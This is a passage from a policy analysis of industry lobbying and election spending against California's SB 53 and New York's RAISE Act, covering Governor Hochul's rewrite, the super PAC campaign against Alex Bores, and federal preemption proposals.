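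This comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline. Signing a joint letter takes less effort than registering a position with a committee, and Engine, which signed the NetChoice letter, kept criticizing SB 53 without appearing on the list. The Consumer Technology Association signed neither letter but opposed both bills, and it asked for a veto of SB 1047 in SIIA and CTA (2024). Still, the decline is large, and Google, Meta and Y Combinator also disappeared from the public campaign.

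The objections changed more than the groups making them. In 2024 the Chamber of Commerce complained mainly about liability for what other people did with a model, the requirement to be able to shut models down, and a duty on cloud companies to collect information about their customers. SB 53 contained none of these, and complaints about them largely disappeared, as the cost view predicts. The associations' remaining objections to SB 53 were mostly about details, such as the size of the fine.

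Two older objections survived almost unchanged. In 2024, NetChoice and its allies had written that no amendment could fix SB 1047's basic fault, which was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". McCune said much the same about SB 53. The second objection was that the federal government, not California, should make the rules. Making SB 53 lighter could not meet either objection, and both were most prominent in the statements from Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network. The California record is more consistent with these opponents acting on principle, or objecting to state rules, than with them objecting to the bill's cost.

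The associations also softened their tone. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair SB 1047. A year later, the Chamber and its allies wrote that they could not support SB 53 as it stood but expected amendments could solve its problems.

In its 2024 veto request, the Chamber also said that many of its members backed the voluntary safety commitments companies had made to the White House, and that it would "even support doing something similar" in California the next year, through an executive order or a bill. SB 53 turned much of what the large developers already did voluntarily into law. The Chamber had not promised to accept fines or special whistleblower rules, so it did not clearly break its word by not supporting the bill. But SB 53 was far closer to the Chamber's offer than SB 1047 had been,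 and the Chamber's most favorable position on it was still conditional opposition.

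## New York: the campaign against the RAISE Act and its rewriting

In New York, unlike in California, the bill was cut back after the legislature had voted on it. Both houses passed a strict version in June 2025 and Governor Hochul rewrote it that December, so it is easier to tell which version each opponent was responding to.

The Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. An early 2026 investigation by San Francisco Public Press found that legislators had received 79 letters about the bill, 73 of them in support. After losing in the legislature, opponents turned to the governor.

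### How a governor can rewrite a bill that has passed

New York's procedure gave the RAISE Act's opponents six months to persuade Governor Hochul. A governor can wait until late in the year to ask the legislature to send her a bill it has passed, and the bill dies if she has not acted by the end of the year. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Hochul used nearly all of that time.

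The governor can also ask for changes by sending the sponsors a "redline", a copy of the bill with her edits marked, which they then negotiate. If they agree, she signs the original bill and the legislature passes the changes as a chapter amendment. The sponsors bargain from a weak position because she can veto the bill if they don't agree. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, noted that Hochul has actively used this process as an alternative to vetoes.

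Most of the bargaining happens in private. Hochul's redline became public only because people who had seen it described it to reporters, and much of the account of the negotiations below comes from anonymous sources who disliked her proposal.

### What the campaign spent

The American Innovators Network, the Andreessen Horowitz-backed coalition of startups and investors, began campaigning against the RAISE Act while the bill was still before the legislature. It sent lawmakers a memo opposing the act and two other AI bills, and planned to spend more than $100,000 on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*.

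Transformer found in state disclosure records that by October 2025 the network had signed contracts worth over $250,000 with lobbying firms. One firm, J Strategies, was to provide "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to speak up for "responsible AI" and organizing petitions. The network had also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising since the start of June. It spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act, and these were displayed more than 6 million times. It spent another $57,000 to $70,000 on Facebook advertisements, which were displayed about 2 million times. Some linked to a form letter for readers to send to Hochul.

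The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities, joined the campaign late in the year, running advertisements from November 23 titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth." *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, reported that the advertisements cost $17,000 to $25,000 and could have reached more than two million people. The alliance's members include Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, as well as New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. Field asked several of the universities whether they knew about the campaign, and none answered, so their membership is poor evidence that they opposed the bill.

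The largest companies worked less visibly. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta focused their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). This shows that the bill mattered to them, but it doesn't show what they asked lawmakers to do.

Both sides also raised money for Hochul's reelection. David Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York's technology companies, held fundraisers for her. Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, co-hosted one in October that brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said donations had no effect on government decisions.

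These sums are small for a fight over companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Bores raised about as much at a single fundraiser as the network had committed to lobbyists. Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, still told Transformer that he had seen nothing as intense since his bill on children and social media two years earlier. More of the campaign's effect may have come from the super PAC Leading the Future, which started advertising against Bores the week Hochul sent her redline.

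### What the letters objected to

On May 12, 2025, eight organizations and one individual sent legislative leaders a letter against the bill, the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The signatories included NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress, CCIA and Engine. The AI Alliance (2025) also wrote in opposition on June 10, two days before the vote. On June 17, NetChoice and CCIA (2025) each asked Hochul to veto the bill, and the Chamber of Progress later did the same.

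Some of the opponents' objections were to the duties and penalties in the bill as it then stood. Others would apply to any law that requires developers to disclose their safety practices.

| Objection | Who raised it | Does it apply to the final law? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audits | May joint letter | No. Lawmakers removed the audits before the June vote |
| Fines tied to computing costs and staff numbers | May joint letter | No. The June text had fixed maximums, which Hochul cut by 90 percent |
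| Blame for what other people do with a model | May joint letter, AI Alliance, NetChoice, CCIA | Much less, because the bar on release is gone |
| Vague standards, such as "unreasonable risk" | NetChoice, AI Alliance | Partly. Developers now set more of their own standards |
| A threat to openly released models | AI Alliance, CCIA | Much less, for the same reasons |
| Conflict with other states' rules | May joint letter, NetChoice | Less, because most of the text copies SB 53 |
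| Computing power is a poor measure of risk | AI Alliance | Yes |
| Paperwork that does not improve safety | May joint letter, AI Alliance | Yes |
| Compelled speech | NetChoice | Yes |
| No demonstrated need for the law | May joint letter, Chamber of Progress | Yes |

The most common objection was that the bill blamed developers for other people's conduct. This was closely tied to the bar on release, because complying with it required a developer to judge in advance what strangers might do with its model. Hedger, writing for NetChoice, said no company could confidently interpret the phrases "unreasonable risk", "reasonably foreseeable" misuse and "reasonable protections". The AI Alliance argued that the problem was worse for developers that release their models openly, because other companies then control how people use them. It predicted that the bill would amount to a ban on large open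 models in New York.

The complaints about the June text were serious, but CCIA and the others overstated them. The bill applied only to very large models and very severe harms, and it required reasonable precautions instead of perfect foresight. Developers of open models did have more reason to worry than their competitors, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

The AI Alliance also attacked disclosure directly, writing that the published safety protocol would add "layers of busy work" and distract companies from the risk assessments they already did. It called the bill "obsolete before it is even voted on", because developers can build powerful models with less and less computing power. SB 53 requires a similar document and uses the same computing threshold, so both complaints would apply to it too.

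The Chamber of Progress made the broadest objection, telling Hochul that the bill lacked a clear rationale, a concrete public benefit and any "demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today." The May letter had likewise called the bill premature and pointed out that it exempted Empire AI, a state-backed computing project for universities. The signatories asked why any powerful models should be exempt if such models were dangerous. That is a fair objection to the exemption but a weak argument against covering private developers, which train most of the largest models.

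Before the vote, lawmakers removed the audits that the May letter had singled out. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that they also dropped whistleblower protections, which Bores's office thought state labor law mostly covered already. NetChoice and CCIA still asked for a veto in June, without mentioning audits. A narrow objection to audits therefore doesn't explain their position, but every other view remains consistent with it, because the bill kept the bar on release and fines of up to $30 million.

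The American Innovators Network aimed its public campaign at small companies. Its page *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* warned that the $100 million threshold counted a company's spending over its whole life, so that "every startup will eventually be covered." It also objected that the bill covered models distilled from larger ones, even if they cost as little as $5 million to produce. The first claim was exaggerated, because a company also had to have trained a frontier model, and most startups never will. The complaint about distilled models was more reasonable. The page also argued that the bill duplicated what developers already did, regulated hypothetical harms and would add to a patchwork of state laws.

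### What Hochul changed

On December 9, 2025, Hochul sent a redline that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with text nearly identical to SB 53. By then AI companies and startups were urging her to bring the bill closer to the California law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Groups that had wanted no law at all in June could now hope for one with nearly the same requirements the largest developers already had to follow in California.

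Her proposal removed the bar on release, extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days and capped fines at $1 million. It replaced the threshold based on computing costs with one based on revenue, and dropped the provisions on distilled models. In *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, one person who described the redline to Lapowsky complained that dropping these provisions "let China off the hook", because lawmakers had written them with the Chinese developer DeepSeek in mind.

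The sponsors considered the proposal unacceptable, and for a while neither side compromised. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes what they won back before Hochul signed the bill on December 19. The 72-hour deadline returned, and it now also starts when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Fines for repeated violations rose to $3 million. Developers would have to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while Hochul's draft had required them to describe only how they approached those risks. The state would also get a new oversight office.

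They did not recover the bar on release, the threshold based on computing costs, or the early warnings, including the duty to report stolen model weights before the theft had hurt anyone. Billy Richling, Gounardes's communications director, told San Francisco Public Press that the senator had written the original provision to close a loophole in California's law. Gounardes said of Hochul's staff, "We could not get them to see our point of view."

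Hochul gave two reasons for the changes. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity". That was close to NetChoice's complaint about vague standards. Axios reported that she also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California while the federal government had no rules.

Gounardes blamed pressure from venture capitalists, and one of Lapowsky's sources guessed that Leading the Future had "scared" Governor Hochul. The timing fits, but lobbying alone doesn't seem to explain her redline. Lapowsky's sources said that it went further than Tech:NYC had wanted, and that in negotiations the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. If Hochul had simply been following the lobbyists, she would have had no reason to give them more than they asked for. President Trump was also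 preparing an order against state AI laws, which he signed two days after the redline, and Hochul may have thought that matching California's law was the safest way to keep any law at all.

The sponsors introduced the agreed amendment on January 6, 2026. At 455 lines, it was more than twice as long as the act it replaced. San Francisco Public Press calculated that the provisions taken from California were about a 95 percent match for SB 53. The legislature was supposed to finish by March 19, when the original act would otherwise take effect, but Hochul did not sign the amendment until March 27. The strict June text therefore seems to have been formally in effect for about a week.

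### Who stopped opposing

Because the final text is so close to SB 53, it should have satisfied anyone who objected only to the June version's extra burdens. The table compares what the main actors did before and after Hochul's changes. As in the California table, a blank cell means no public statement was found.

| | June 2025 text | Signed law, with Hochul's changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | | Supported it, but still preferred a federal standard |
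| Anthropic | Worried about its breadth and about smaller companies | Supported it |
| Google | Lobbied on it; position unknown | |
| Meta | Lobbied on it; position unknown. Member of the AI Alliance, which opposed it | |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Criticized it and backed the American Innovators Network | |
| American Innovators Network | Asked for a veto | Shared its aims and welcomed the changes, but objected to a patchwork |
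| Tech:NYC | Wanted it closer to SB 53 | Welcomed it |
| NetChoice | Asked for a veto | |
| CCIA | Asked for a veto | |
| Chamber of Progress | Asked for a veto | |
| AI Alliance | Opposed it | |

OpenAI seems to have cared more about whether state rules matched than about whether states made rules at all. Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said that New York joining California was "a big step in the right direction", according to Andrews. Four months earlier, he had asked Newsom to excuse developers from separate state duties if they made federal or European commitments. If OpenAI had objected to any state rules, it should have seen a second state law as making matters worse.

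However, OpenAI gave up little by supporting the law. SB 53 already imposed the same duties on it, and Lapowsky pointed out that copying them into New York law was largely redundant. The main difference was that a second attorney general could enforce them. OpenAI's support therefore shows that it could tolerate disclosures it already had to make, but not that it would have chosen to make them.

Anthropic's position had to change less. When the bill passed, Jack Clark, the company's policy head, worried about how broad it was and about the risk to smaller companies, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Gounardes replied that the criticism "misses the mark", because he had designed the bill to leave small companies out. The $500 million revenue threshold dealt with most of Clark's concern, and Anthropic then supported the law, as the cost and drafting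 view predicts.

Tech:NYC (2025) also changed its tone after the signing, calling the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Its members operate in many states, so two nearly identical laws were better for them than two different ones.

The American Innovators Network only partly dropped its objections. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, executive director Vanessa Day said the group shared the law's aim of making AI more transparent and appreciated Hochul's changes for small companies. She no longer predicted that the law would crush startups or drive businesses out of the state. But she was still concerned that it added to a patchwork of state rules for small developers, and she called a federal framework "absolutely essential".

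Day's remaining objection does not fit the final law well, because the law leaves out almost all small developers and its rules mostly repeat California's. She may have been thinking of AI bills in other states, which this law could not have fixed. She also wrote that New York's role was to enforce laws against harmful uses of AI, which reflects Andreessen Horowitz's long-standing distinction between regulating use and regulating development. The network's conduct therefore supports the cost view in part, since its opposition softened when the law became less burdensome. Its remaining opposition matches an objection to state rules, combined with some of the firm's principle that governments should regulate use rather than development.

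On the self-interest view, opponents should have attacked the new office's power to add rules, but neither Tech:NYC nor the network mentioned it. This is some evidence against that view, although a group that has just won most of what it wanted has good reason not to criticize the result.

The silence of NetChoice, CCIA, the Chamber of Progress and the AI Alliance is harder to interpret. Between December and March, the June text would have applied without the amendment, so anyone who attacked the amendment risked leaving the bar on release and the $30 million fines in force. Even a group that opposed every AI law on principle had good reason to stay silent until Hochul signed the amendment.

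### The new office and a stronger bill

By the fall of 2026, New York was preparing to enforce the law. In September, Hochul announced that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would be deputy director of the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). He was its first full-time employee, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office will write annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. Hochul said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", an idea from SB 1047.

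Large developers have been able to register since November 10 and must do so by January 1, 2027. The law exempts the incident reports they file from public records requests, so the public will not see them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). On the day registration opened, the state announced a research center at Binghamton University that will test AI systems independently, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026).

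Gounardes did not wait for the law to take effect before trying to strengthen it. At the end of October he and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced a bill they call the RAISE Act 2.0. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, describes its main provisions:

- **Coverage.** The bill would apply to developers of frontier models that have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, including companies with no products to sell.
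- **Outside examiners.** Independent experts with a state license would check developers' safety practices and risk assessments.
- **Reports.** Developers would report every three months on how much of their AI research they have automated. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk.
- **Limits on computing power.** DIGIT could restrict the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.
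- **Court orders.** The Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including the use of a model in New York.

Several of these would restore provisions that Gounardes had lost. The June text included a spending threshold and early warnings, and the bill as first introduced included outside audits. The limits on computing power are new and go well beyond anything in the RAISE Act or SB 1047.

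The bill is the best evidence so far for the opponents' warning that a light law would lead to a heavier one. Bores had said at the signing that SB 53 was "merely a first step", and Gounardes had told San Francisco Public Press that he would come back to fix what Hochul removed. A company that opposed the light law for fear of what might follow had reason to worry. But the first law did not lead to the new bill on its own. Ben Snyder of Encode, which supports the new bill, told Fox-Sowell that the year's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, had strengthened the case for it. Lawmakers could have drawn the same conclusion even if New York had passed nothing in 2025. The legislature has not yet voted on the bill, and Hochul could rewrite it as she did the last one.

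### An argument against other rules

In October 2026 the New York City Council considered ten AI bills, on subjects including chatbots, deepfakes and outside testing. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that because the state had recently enacted the RAISE Act, the council should ask whether its own bills were necessary (Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*).

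The Chamber's positions resemble the objections to the June text. It opposed requiring outside validation before a company could sell an AI system, because this could amount to prior approval. It also opposed whistleblower rewards and lawsuits by private parties. It was more favorable to disclosure. It supported making AI incidents more transparent, as long as companies had time to check the facts, and protecting employees who report public safety concerns in good faith.

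A business group that wanted the RAISE Act repealed would have been unlikely to cite it as a reason for the city not to pass its own laws. But citing the act this way does not amount to supporting it, and the Chamber may have preferred the state law alone to the state law plus ten city laws. The Chamber's argument is also weak, because the RAISE Act covers catastrophic risks from a handful of developers and does not address deceptive chatbots or deepfakes.

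## Election spending against the RAISE Act's sponsor

Leading the Future spent $8.16 million to keep Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, out of Congress. It spent most of that money after Governor Hochul turned the act into a near copy of SB 53. An opponent who objected only to the cost of the act's June 2025 text would have had little reason to spend money against Bores by then.

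### Who funds Leading the Future and what it wants

Investors and technology executives launched the network in August 2025 with a planned budget of $100 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*). Its leaders are Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Democratic politicians, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant. Vlasto also speaks for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose methods the network copied. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who favor unwelcome regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties.

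The main committee passes money to two others, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) put the network's total funding above $125 million, but that figure includes another $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz itself, which may be the founders' money counted twice. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) put the total at more than $75 million.

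The network says it will oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and politicians who support those policies. It says it accepts AI regulation as long as Congress takes the lead. Its stated objection is therefore to states making the rules, but its mission is broad enough to let it oppose almost any AI law.

### The choice of Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future named Bores its first target, citing the RAISE Act. It accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the American AI industry, according to Common Dreams. Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science and worked in technology for nearly a decade, answered that companies afraid of regulators who understood their business were "telling on themselves".

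At that point the only version of the bill was the strict one the legislature had passed in June. Targeting Bores therefore shows hostility to that bill, but not to a light transparency law.

The network's later position on the act makes its spending harder to explain. *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had opposed Bores's original proposal but "acceded to a modified version" that became law. The network still had not forgiven Bores, however, and continued to call his views extreme.

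### When the money came

Super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission what they spend for or against each federal candidate. The table lists Think Big's spending against Bores alongside the act's progress.

| Date | Spending against Bores | Stage of the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Advertising begins | Hochul proposes her rewrite, then signs the act on December 19 |
| February 14, 2026 | $1.22 million since January 1 | Awaiting the amendment |
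| End of April 2026 | Over $2.4 million in total | Final text, signed March 27 |
| June 9, 2026 | $6.47 million since January 1 | Final text |
| Final total | $8.16 million | Final text |

The June figure comes from Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), the February figure from an earlier Think Big filing, the April figure from Campaign Legal Center, and the final total from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). By these figures, at least 79 percent of the spending came after Hochul signed the act, and about $5.7 million, or 70 percent, came after the end of April, when the final text had been law for a month.

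The late surge in spending shows that rewriting the act didn't persuade the network to stop. It doesn't mean that the network had grown more hostile, because campaigns usually spend most heavily just before a vote.

Groups favoring regulation spent more than twice as much to help Bores. Rogelberg put their total at $19 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that about $15 million of it came from Public First, a network that former Democratic congressman Brad Carson runs to counter Leading the Future. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, launched a separate super PAC that spent $3.3 million.

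Anthropic's share of this is hard to calculate. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in Carson's network, which he said had already raised $30 million elsewhere. Sledge reported that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions on the condition that none of it is spent on elections. That condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns but can free other donors' money for them.

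### What the advertisements said

At least one of the early advertisements addressed AI law, arguing that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", WYSU reported. This objection to states making rules fits the final act poorly, because most of the act matches California's law.

The federal filings do not show how much of the $8.16 million paid for this argument, because they list the price of each purchase and a short label, such as "digital advertising" or "direct mail production", but not the message. Think Big paid nearly all its money to one company, formed in October 2025, that had no website and no other known political client. Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission in May 2026 that this arrangement illegally hid who was doing the work.

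In its public statements, the network increasingly attacked Bores's supporters instead of his law. Vlasto said Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Rival candidates repeated the charge in debates. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, told Bores he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

### The June primary

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, a fellow State Assembly member who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He then promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores.

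The simplest reading is that the network's spending worked, since it set out to keep the RAISE Act's sponsor out of Congress and he lost the primary. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of the network's first victories in a competitive election.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had supported the RAISE Act, thought the attacks on Bores had backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. The Verge (2026) gives this some support, describing Bores as a front-runner in May even though his campaign bought its first advertisement only on May 11. But Public First had by then been advertising for him for about three months, so the attacks were not the only thing making him better known.

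Adam Kovacevich founded the Chamber of Progress, which had asked Hochul to veto the act. He thought neither side had won, because Leading the Future had not stopped a supporter of regulation from taking the seat and Public First had not elected a prominent champion of it. Before the vote, Carson had said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that Carson's side would win either way.

Nobody can tell how much this spending affected the result. Lasher was already the favorite, he had the retiring congressman's backing, and a group funded by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him. When Axios asked about the result, Vlasto did not claim credit and said only that the network would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so his win over its author made little difference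 to the act.

### The candidates it left alone

Transformer's list of Think Big's spending accounts for the full $18.79 million and includes nothing for or against Lasher, who should also have been a target if the network wanted to defeat everyone who supported a transparency law. Bores was the only candidate the committee opposed, and 43 percent of its spending went to opposing him.

Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and ran for Congress in 2026, but Think Big spent nothing against him. A group determined to punish legislators for writing state AI laws would have had more reason to attack Wiener than Bores, whose only major AI law was weaker than SB 1047.

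Timing may explain why the network targeted Bores rather than Wiener. When it chose its first target, Newsom had already signed Wiener's SB 53, but Hochul was still deciding what to do with Bores's RAISE Act, so attacking Bores could put pressure on her. That would explain the November announcement but not the millions the network spent after the RAISE Act's text was final. The network may also have thought Wiener would be harder to beat, or decided that one example was enough.

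Think Big supported 16 Democrats, including the New York representatives Ritchie Torres, Joseph Morelle and Yvette Clarke. None of them sat in the California or New York legislature in 2025, so none voted on SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Think Big's support for them therefore doesn't show whether the network would back someone who had voted for either law.

### Hostility, deterrence or a federal rule

These comparisons suggest that the network was opposing Bores himself rather than the RAISE Act as it now stands. It had accepted the final version of the act, and it ignored both Lasher and Wiener. It seems to have opposed Bores because of the stricter bill he had written and what he might write next.

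Deterrence explains the pattern better. Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, told WYSU that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have an "enormous impact" on AI regulation. She thought a major aim on both sides was to send a message to other candidates. Kovacevich likewise told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning politicians not to push for AI regulation without the industry's input. If that is right, Lasher was safe because he had only added his name to someone else's bill.

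After his defeat, Bores said that a "handful of oligarchs" had set out to make people afraid to stand up to them. A spokesperson for a Public First committee called the spending retaliation for the RAISE Act, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. Both accounts come from the network's opponents, and they don't easily explain its decision not to attack Wiener. If the network wanted to frighten state legislators, he was the best-known one it could have made an example of.

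The warning does not seem to have worked well. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a much stricter successor to the RAISE Act four months after Bores lost. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios reported that he won his race for the state Senate after criticizing AI super PACs, and planned to keep working on AI there. But these cases cannot show that nobody was deterred, because politicians who decided not to propose a bill would not appear in the record.

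The network's spending is better evidence that it wanted to make an example of an ambitious regulator than that it was choosing votes for a federal bill. The network's explanation is that it wants a single national rule. Keeping Bores out of Congress could have served that purpose if he was likely to resist a weak federal law that overrode New York's. But Lasher might resist one just as firmly, and the network made no effort to stop him. The filings cannot show whether the network acted out of principle or self-interest.

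### OpenAI and its president's money

Journalists and candidates often attributed the attacks on Bores to OpenAI. The company rejected this in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, saying that it had not donated to candidates or campaigns and that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It wrote that it "does not direct" the network or "have visibility into their operations".

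That account seems incomplete. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that OpenAI's Christopher Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy also believed he had picked Vlasto to help lead it, which neither organization denied when Transformer asked. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that supported the RAISE Act, called the network Lehane's "brainchild" and accused OpenAI of outright lies. The evidence doesn't establish those claims. A senior executive can help create an organization without his employer controlling what it later does.

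OpenAI's staff were not united behind its president. By early June, employees had made 21 contributions to Bores, totaling $57,500, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal messages to describe how colleagues pressured Brockman. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reported that Brockman wrote to colleagues in June that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, although the network said he and his wife had promised $50 million.

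A donor's gift does not establish an employer's position, and OpenAI had publicly supported the signed version of the RAISE Act months before most of the attacks on Bores, the act's author. Andreessen Horowitz's Collin McCune, however, said at the network's launch that the firm was using it to support politicians who understood AI's promise. The campaign against Bores is therefore reasonable evidence of Andreessen Horowitz's attitude, but only weak evidence of OpenAI's.

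### Meta's committees and the November results

Meta runs its political spending separately. WYSU reported that Meta has funded super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google both support another focused on California's legislative races. Meta praised SB 53, but it could still spend money on these races to prevent a stricter law, because state legislators write the laws that could follow. But companies have many interests in Sacramento, and this spending does not show that Meta meant to punish anyone for supporting SB 53.

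After the Bores race, Leading the Future became much more cautious. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent in competitive races had supported losing candidates.

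These defeats make the network's threats less frightening to state legislators who want to regulate AI. They are much weaker evidence about whether voters like transparency laws. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the backlash largely to data centers, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act regulates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

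## Whether opponents would accept the same rules from Congress

Many opponents of SB 53 and the RAISE Act have said they want a federal law, and several federal proposals since 2025 test whether they mean it. The first would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them. By 2026 the main bills combined preemption (overriding state law with federal law) with heavier safety duties than California's.

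### The 2025 moratorium

In the first half of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, to impose a 10-year moratorium on states enforcing AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate. The moratorium exempted laws that apply to everyone and contained no federal safety rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, wrote that it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

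The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has 41 entries, including many of the groups that fought the state bills, such as Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators Network, NetChoice, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association. Google, Meta, the US Chamber of Commerce and David Sacks are also on the list. The Meat Institute and the National Apartment Association are too, probably because the moratorium would have blocked state rules on businesses that use AI as well as on those that develop it. OpenAI, Microsoft, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress are not listed, although that doesn't show that they opposed the moratorium.

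The first entry names Marc Andreessen as well as his firm. He appears never to have commented publicly on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the entry is the clearest sign of how a leading accelerationist viewed such state laws.

Support for the moratorium doesn't show what someone thought of light transparency laws, because hardly any existed yet. SB 53 gained its disclosure requirements a week after the moratorium failed, and the RAISE Act still barred risky releases at that point. Supporters could have had much stricter bills in mind. But anyone who backed the moratorium was willing to go without state rules for a decade, with no guarantee that Congress would write its own.

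The American Innovators Network described the measure more mildly, as a "temporary pause". In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, the group said it had become impossible for startups to comply with many state regimes on a "paper-thin budget". It also offered to work with state lawmakers on model AI legislation in the meantime. That offer is hard to reconcile with the moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing many of the laws that might have resulted. Y Combinator did not campaign publicly against SB 53, but the network lists it as a partner, so it belonged to a coalition that wanted to block state AI laws.

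The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Later that year, its supporters considered adding a similar provision to the annual defense bill, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes preemption. That attempt also failed.

In between, Cruz proposed a federal AI framework and the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal regulations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes 25 supporters, among them Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators Network, Meta, Microsoft, NetChoice, TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce. These groups wanted relief from federal rules as well as state ones, so their objections were not limited to state regulation. But a company might want an exemption from an outdated federal rule without opposing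 a new disclosure law.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

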